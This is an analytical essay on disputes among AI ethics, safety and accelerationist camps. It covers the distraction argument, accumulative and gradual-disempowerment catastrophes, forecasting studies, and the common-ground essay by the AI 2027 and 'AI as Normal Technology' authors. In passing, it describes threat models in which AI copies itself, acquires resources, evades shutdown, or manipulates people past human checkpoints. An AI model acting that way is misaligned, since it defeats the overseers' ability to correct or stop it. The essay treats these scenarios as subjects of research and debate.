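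In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and they don't always go together. Lending software that discriminates is present-day technology, but if it entrenches inequality for generations, its effects are long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such cases because they fit neither label.

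They also showed how the labels lead people to argue against claims their opponents haven't made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Etzioni and Bostrom mostly disagreed about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible.

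The labels have also become confusing, since something called "long-term" may happen this decade. Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the most respected forecast of 2020 put transformative AI about thirty years away, while by 2024 many people in and around the leading labs expected it within ten.

### Facts, values and strategy

The camps disagree about facts, values and strategy. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate empirical disagreements, such as how fast AI will improve, from normative ones, such as whether people owe more to the living than to future generations. They count doubts about whether anyone can do useful work on a problem yet as empirical, but it helps to treat these doubts as a matter of strategy. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, expressed that kind of doubt when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying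 about overpopulation on Mars. The table sorts the five questions from the first section into these three categories.

| Question | Facts | Values | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable, and how soon? | Whether present methods lead to AGI, and when | None directly | Whether work on systems that don't exist yet can be useful |
| Can people keep control? | Whether capable systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend | How small a chance of disaster is acceptable | Whether to fix today's faults first or study future systems directly |
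| Whose harms and benefits? | How many people each harm reaches, and how badly | How much weight to give future people and the worst off | Which harms a given budget can reduce most |
| Who should decide? | Whether companies and regulators do what they promise | Whether affected people have a right to decide even when experts might choose better | Licensing, public ownership or open competition |
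| How much evidence? | How much warning a disaster would give | Whether a needless ban is worse than a late one | Whether to act now or wait for agreed danger signs |

The last row is only partly a scientific matter, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Two people who agree about every experiment could therefore vote differently on a ban. An accelerationist who thinks a year's delay would lead to thousands of deaths will ask for strong evidence first, while someone who thinks the alternative to a ban is extinction will accept much weaker evidence.

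Much of the dispute over facts arises because ethics researchers tend to judge AI as it is, while safety researchers tend to judge where it is heading. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, an ethics researcher concludes that lawyers shouldn't rely on it. A safety researcher expects the next version to make fewer such mistakes and asks what a version that made none could do. Both approaches are sensible for some decisions. A court considering a tool this year should look at how it performs now, but governments negotiating a treaty that will take ten years should consider how AI is likely to change.

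Since 2020, people who extrapolated from the trend have predicted AI capabilities better than those who didn't, but that doesn't show they are right about control. The contrast between the two groups is also too neat, since writers such as those at AI Now make their own projections about where corporate power is heading.

Häggström thinks the most important factual issue is whether existential risk from AI is real. He argues that people can build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, that they may do so fairly soon, and that its goals may conflict with human welfare unless they take great care. If the risk is real, he argues, calls to stop talking about it are misguided, and if it is not, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere. He says his own sympathies are mostly with the safety camp. He finds that ethicists who dismiss the risk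 rarely explain why, and speculates about psychological reasons.

Asking whether the risk is "real" is too crude a test, because a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-five chance are both real but justify very different budgets. The word "risk" is also ambiguous. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) lists four meanings that researchers give it: an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the damage. One person may call the risk negligible because the probability is low, while an opponent may call it enormous after multiplying the same probability by eight billion deaths.

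Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), suggest that people can often leave such disagreements unresolved. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", which he developed to describe how judges can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the theory behind it. Similarly, both camps could support a law that requires outside audits of AI models, one to catch discrimination and the other to catch dangerous abilities.

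Such an agreement may break down during drafting. An auditor with limited hours has to divide them between testing for bias and testing whether a model helps with bioweapons, and the camps would divide them differently. Stix and Maas mention disagreements over values, but they say much more about disagreements over evidence and practicality, where compromise is easier.

In a related proposal, Bristow and colleagues suggest that a government can give different departments responsibility for different AI risks, so that nobody has to rank them all. They also observe that both camps fear design flaws that become harder to reverse once the technology has spread, but differ over what developers can do about them. In this account, ethics researchers hold developers responsible even for deep social problems, while safety researchers doubt that developers can solve even the technical problems.

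Bristow and colleagues believe their advice against us-and-them thinking also applies to disputes with accelerationists, but it applies less well there because a company can't both slow down and speed up, whereas it can pay for bias audits and alignment research in the same year. Häggström notes that people have proposed every possible pairing of the three camps. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom he counts as an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an ethicist, argued that AI poses no existential threat, against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Émile Torres groups safety with acceleration because both want superintelligence eventually. Häggström groups ethics with safety because both want caution. Each pairing is reasonable for a different question. LeCun and Mitchell agreed about control, while Torres is discussing who should decide on humanity's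 future and Häggström is discussing regulation.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn the distraction argument into explicit steps. They draw on a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and reported remarks by Gebru, among others. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their version runs roughly as follows:

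1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - (a) more hype and investment in AI;
   - (b) technology executives who dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves;
   - (c) AI companies that steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - (d) politicians who concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

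Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues test premise 1 by asking whether each effect exists and whether talk of existential risk caused it.

On (a), they report that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT caused both the increase in funding and the increase in fear. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but not for every company. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of fear of advanced AI, so the fear did attract some investment.

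On (b), they agree that executives are prominent, but point out that executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually while playing down the risks. Executives' wealth and power therefore explain their prominence better than talk of extinction does. This is a good reply, though it doesn't explain why governments wanted to hear from AI executives on this subject.

Their evidence on (c) is thin because it consists of two anecdotes, which can't establish what companies usually talk about. The first is that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024. The second is that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators.

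They do better on (d). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Politicians didn't stop addressing present harms, though they might have done more about them if the catastrophic-risk bill had not taken up legislators' time.

Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction also makes the argument too easy to defeat. Premise 1 requires all four effects, so it fails if any one of them is missing. But a critic may think a single effect causes all the harm. For example, someone who complains that ministers spend their limited time on the wrong bill doesn't need to prove anything about investment.

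Swoboda and colleagues reply to premise 2 that attention isn't always zero-sum and that concern about extinction may make people more concerned about other AI risks too, though they concede that some distraction is possible. Häggström argues more generally that if the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains, but if safety draws new people to the whole subject, enough of the added attention may go to ethics to leave it better off.

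Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI, and 80 of them are about present harms. Then extinction becomes a popular topic, and the share about present harms falls to 50%. If the total stays at 100, there are 30 fewer articles about present harms. If the total rises to 160, there are still 80, and if it rises to 200, there are 100. The break-even point is the old share divided by the new one, 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so present harms get more articles than before whenever the total exceeds 1.6 times its original level.

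Even that gain wouldn't refute premise 2, because it is measured against the month before the extinction talk began. The fair comparison is with what would have happened without that talk. If ChatGPT alone would have raised the total to 200 articles and left the share about present harms at 80%, present harms would have had 160 articles, 60 more than they got with the extinction talk. But if the total would have reached only 110 with the same share, present harms would have had 88 articles, 12 fewer than they got.

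So the example leaves premise 2 open. A smaller share may be a loss or a gain, and we can tell which only with evidence about the missing comparison, from experiments or records of coverage and funding. The answer may also vary by resource. News coverage of AI can grow a great deal, but a legislative session has a limited number of days, so a smaller share of it usually means less time.

Häggström adds that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quieter come from the ethics camp, though he had expected both sides to complain equally. The imbalance is weak evidence about who is right, since a camp that already has the public's attention has little reason to complain about losing it.

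### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh gives a deeper reason to doubt that the camps must compete. Most writing about existential risk describes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligence suddenly seizing control. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

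Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer believe anything they read can't agree on what is happening. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms alone would have ended civilisation, but each made it harder to recover from the others.

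If catastrophe can happen this way, work on misinformation, surveillance and job loss is also work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh concludes that governments need central control of the most advanced AI, similar to that of nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that watch for harms building up across sectors.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. The story makes an accumulative catastrophe conceivable but doesn't show how likely it is.

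In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow catastrophe that needs no cyberattack. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so businesses depend on people as workers and customers. Governments depend on people as taxpayers.

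If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Wages would shrink, and with them people's power as consumers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence the laws and culture that might have restrained them. All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. People might end up comfortable but without influence, or they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

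Swoboda and colleagues examine the popular reassurance that people would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy them, such as building it, automating the whole economy and giving it access to weapons, and that they could stop at any of them. They reply that a superintelligence could get round the later checkpoints by manipulating people. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, people may notice a checkpoint and still pass it even if no machine manipulates them, because any company or country that stops alone falls behind.

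These two kinds of slow catastrophe are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Kasirzadeh describes damage from AI that people misuse, deploy carelessly or build badly, while Kulveit and colleagues describe damage from AI that works well. Hiring software that treats every applicant fairly would reduce the build-up of injustice that worries Kasirzadeh, but it might also encourage employers to hand over more decisions to machines, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Fixing present harms will therefore not always reduce the long-run danger, so people have to check each case.

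*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both works, points out that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption is questionable because people who are losing their jobs can still vote. The local ballots against data centres in November 2026 are a small example of how voters might interrupt AI's advance, though developers can build in a more receptive county instead.

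### The conflict of values that remains

Even if the camps accepted all this and agreed on every probability, they would still disagree about how much weight to give future people. How much that disagreement matters depends on the probability of catastrophe. If AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected toll would be about 160 million people, which is serious even without counting the unborn. Häggström leaves future generations out of public debate for a similar reason, and would rather tell people that they and their families may die within years.

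If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected number of deaths among people alive today falls to about 8,000. Someone who gives equal weight to a trillion possible future people would add another million to that figure and might still put extinction first. Someone who thinks we owe more to people who already exist would probably turn to present harms. Any disagreement between the two would be about how much we owe future people, since they agree on the facts. The futurists Baum describes went further and thought transformative AI deserved attention at any probability above zero.

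The camps also disagree about justice. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who gives priority to the worst off is likely to work on fairness whatever they think about certainty and extremity. Häggström suspects that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups have trouble making sense of a disaster that kills everyone equally. A more charitable explanation is that measures to prevent the disaster would not affect everyone equally. If a government monitored what people ask AI models in order to catch anyone designing a bioweapon, everyone would be safer, but wrongful suspicion would probably fall most heavily on groups the police already watch. A utilitarian could accept the monitoring if the total benefit were large enough, while someone who puts the worst off first might reject it. Neither position justifies ignoring extinction, because it would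 kill the worst off too.

The camps also disagree about who gets to define harm. Risk managers commonly score each danger for likelihood and impact and then deal with several at once. The safety and ethics camps could in principle fill in the same chart of scores, but someone has to choose which harms it includes. The safety camp usually reserves "existential" for threats to all humanity, whereas Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. If the chart counts only effects on humanity as a whole, the destruction of one small community would score very low for impact.

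Kulveit and colleagues measure how well society works by how far it gives people what they want, and they explicitly set aside whether it is just. Many ethics writers would not set justice aside. One reason, which Bristow and colleagues mention, is that people who have been disadvantaged for a long time often learn to want less. A society could satisfy these people by giving them little, and so score well on Kulveit and colleagues' measure while treating them badly.

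The conflict is clearest if we imagine that researchers have solved alignment and AI reliably does what its makers intend. Many in the safety camp, including Joe Carlsmith, want to hold back superintelligence only until then. Torres, by Häggström's account, regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project and would still object, because on this view the makers' intentions are part of the problem. Progress on alignment would therefore bring safety researchers closer to the accelerationists without resolving Torres's objection.

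## Structured debates between people who disagree about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Each has to describe the other's view fairly, and both say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Two exercises on AI risk have used this approach or something close to it. One was a formal study of 22 people with very different levels of concern about extinction. The other was a joint essay by people who had published two rival forecasts.

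### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. A version of the paper later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In 2022, the institute had held a tournament between AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worry.

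For the new study, the institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), all of whom had put the probability of extinction below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. If AI killed 99% of humanity but the survivors rebuilt within ten thousand years, it wouldn't count.

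Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with experts on AI risk.

By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change came from outside events rather than persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

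Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against the simplest, that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. In a closing survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was unsolved and that competition made companies careless. But people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them.

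Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute's study, recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the material the sceptics read. The concerned group is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts generally believe. But the funding can't easily explain the main result, because any bias in the reading list should have made the sceptics more worried, and their views barely changed.

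### How to score a crux

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, in which case events would soon settle much of the argument. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each. They spent about an hour each on four more detailed questions. For every crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the event didn't happen.

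A good crux must have a reasonable chance of happening and must also change the forecast when the answer comes in. The study's score, called value of information, combines the two. If C is the crux event, p is someone's present forecast of catastrophe and q is the forecast after learning the answer, then:

Value of information = P(C) × D(if C happens) + P(not C) × D(if C doesn't happen)

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

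D is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as q moves away from p. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it can, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it can't, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, so the weighted average is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217. Alice's crux scores about 2% of that, which was enough to rank among the concerned group's best.

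A companion score measures how much closer a crux would bring two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. This was the most unifying crux for 49 pairs. The table shows the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases the study gave them.

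| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The study combines Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a joint estimate of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. By the study's own measure, the reduction is 5.35%. That measure uses logarithms, which give more weight to changes among tiny probabilities.

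### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

If the testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would disagree less only if the testers found nothing and Yael became less worried.

Blake was an unusually stubborn sceptic on this question. If the testers had found such abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would have risen tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of that finding. This low expectation is partly a matter of arithmetic. A person who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that figure to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Anyone with a very low forecast must therefore expect new evidence to change it little. Also, nobody should expect a single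 test result to settle what happens in all 70 years between 2030 and 2100.

The two groups also differed on what would change their minds. Concerned participants cared most about alignment. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 on a solution that should work in principle, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether real systems would seek power.

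The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group looked to five alignment researchers and the sceptics to other superforecasters. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the alignment researchers said they would not be swayed if those researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, so the pattern needn't reflect tribal loyalty. But because the two sides trust different people, an announcement by one side's experts could widen the gap between the groups.

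Participants sometimes disagreed about what an event would mean if it happened. Ten said that a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, others as proof that people could control capable AI.

The researchers found that no single near-term event accounted for most of the disagreement. They didn't ask how people would react to several events together, which might account for more of it. The forecasts were also unstable. One question was about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median chance of catastrophe after such events was 37% in ten-minute forecasts but 17% when participants spent an hour on the question.

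### The next thousand years

The third explanation, that the groups had different long-term expectations, had much more support. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a severe fall in human well-being. It also extended the period to a thousand years.

| Period | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
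|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians, so the periods don't add up exactly to the totals. They show that the sceptics also expected trouble, but later. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

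The sceptics gave several reasons for those extra four centuries. A few important tasks might still need people, as self-driving cars have shown. Robots might lag behind software. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic put the chance of this at about 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%. So the groups nearly agreed about how capable AI would become this century but disagreed about whether people would stay in control.

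The two groups' agreement about the next thousand years is less impressive than the totals suggest. It depends partly on including harms that sceptics already took seriously. Sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in ways that severely reduced human well-being by 2100, compared with 2% from the concerned group. Also, nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3023, since most research on forecasting covers questions that resolve within two years.

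The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the whole dispute either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecasts were still 32% and 1%.

### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the participants disagreed about how to reason as well as about AI. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. Concerned participants thought it was extraordinary to claim that people could live safely beside something smarter than themselves, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

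A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described two ways to estimate the probability of human extinction. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction needs five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival needs five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of extinction is about 41%. In either case, a person can do the arithmetic correctly but start from the wrong list.

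Rosenberg and colleagues thought such differences mattered a great deal, but they inferred this from what participants wrote and didn't test it separately. The inference fits their other evidence that sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. This is also a disagreement about how much evidence governments should have before they act.

A single percentage can hide part of this disagreement. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends asking how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. Two people might both put the risk at 5%, one because they found good reasons to think AI is safe and the other because they have almost no evidence either way. The second person should be much keener to fund research.

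### The authors of "AI 2027" meet their opponents

In April 2025 two groups published forecasts that readers soon treated as opposites. One was Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology. The other was "AI 2027", a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. "AI 2027" forecasts that AI will become good enough at AI research to help build its successors, which will build even better ones, until AI far exceeds human abilities.

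The AI Futures Project defends this view against Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and expects the loop to begin within two to ten years. Its argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. The group compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that the pair focus on the most cautious users. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Its scenario also depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company can use its latest model for research immediately.

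In July 2025 Kapoor of "AI as Normal Technology", Thomas Larsen of "AI 2027" and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop run by CSET. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini drafted an essay, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Larsen and their colleague Eli Lifland rewrote it with him until everyone accepted it. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

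The essay uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do but faster and more cheaply. Its eleven points of agreement are:

1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.
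3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities.
4. AI may still fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
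8. Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and governments should protect whistleblowers.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Some of this agreement was easy to reach. Point 2 is close to true by definition, because a machine that could replace people at nearly everything could hardly be normal. Words such as "may" in point 4 also let people with quite different expectations sign. But the authors made some specific commitments too. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later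 than the year in their scenario's title. All of the authors also expected that AI still wouldn't be discovering new science on its own in early 2029, but the mathematical results of 2026 have already contradicted that forecast.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

The authors still disagreed about whether AI can reach strong AGI mostly inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will have to learn from use in the real world, and that this will limit how fast it advances. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of testing put people at risk. Drugs and economic policies also need trials on people, and society won't let anyone run those trials as fast as a computer could.

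The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. If people can learn from so little experience, it argues, machines may one day need as little or less, so the slow learning of today's systems doesn't show a fixed limit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks self-driving cars prove that such a limit exists. It is weaker as evidence that machines will soon learn that quickly, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move.

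The dispute depends partly on whether AI research is more like chess or driving. It is like chess in that researchers can test a new training method on computers, without waiting for patients or passengers. But a model that scores well on research benchmarks may still not be useful outside the laboratory. The "AI 2027" team regards some of these benchmarks as important evidence that automated research is close, while Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how easily AI could do the real job. When they wrote their joint essay, the two groups were working together on better measures.

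The other experts at the July workshop were also divided. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers think AI research is on its way to full automation, while others see its use of AI as an extension of ordinary software tools. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later letter, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. In it, they said their companies were close to fully automating AI research and asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination.

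### Large gaps in probability, smaller gaps in policy

Several of the institute's sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote one. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

That is right for many policies. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them means 48 million expected deaths, and the concerned group's 32% means about 1.5 billion. Either figure would easily justify paying for audits and alignment research.

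Differences in forecasts matter more when a policy has large downsides. Suppose a long ban on advanced AI would remove the whole risk but cause 200 million deaths by delaying medical advances. Someone who expected 1.5 billion deaths without the ban should support it, and someone who expected 48 million should oppose it. So people with very different forecasts can agree on a good deal of policy, but not on a treaty against superintelligence. The sceptics were also commenting as individuals, not voting on particular laws.

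The joint essay is better evidence because its authors agreed on specific measures despite disagreeing "wildly" about the long-term future. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argues that the most urgent disagreements about AI policy come down to whether people think AI is normal. This claim seems too strong for audits, whistleblower protection and government expertise, which the joint authors supported whether or not AI turns out to be normal. The claim is more convincing about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the control over AI can come from other methods, while the "AI 2027" authors expect those methods to fail against strong AGI, so the two sides would divide a safety budget differently.

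### Who took part

Neither exercise recruited anyone as a member of the ethics or accelerationist camps, and the topics covered reflect this. The institute's main question was about extinction or permanent collapse, and the joint essay doesn't discuss discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. Both exercises therefore reveal little about whose harms should weigh most. The joint authors want governments and the public to know more about what companies are doing and want people, not AI, in charge of critical systems, but they don't say whether a company, a regulator or the people affected should have the final word.

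An accelerationist could accept the point about spreading AI through the economy, and an ethics researcher could accept the one about audits. Finding where the two disagree would require different cruxes, such as whether audits reduce discrimination or mainly burden small companies.

Later exercises have widened the subject or the audience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The 272 experts considered many AI risks, not only extinction. For most of these risks, they named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

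*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who chose to attend a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% during the event, far more than the institute's sceptics changed their estimates in eight weeks. Differences between the audiences may explain most of this gap. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

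## How the camps' predictions have turned out

Weeks of argument changed few forecasts, but events have since settled some of them. A prediction needs a date and a clear outcome to be scored fairly, and the score favours one camp only if its opponents expected something else. Safety researchers and their normal-technology critics have published a good number of such predictions. Ethics writers and accelerationists have attached far fewer dates to theirs, which makes it harder to show whether they were right.

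### How fast AI improved

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave extinction a higher probability than superforecasters did. The 169 participants also answered short-range questions, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

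| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters in all four rows. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the true ratio is much smaller.

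It may also reflect enthusiasm as much as insight. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. The experts predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

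Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's forecasts of existential risk. The results therefore support people who expected fast progress, whatever they thought about extinction.
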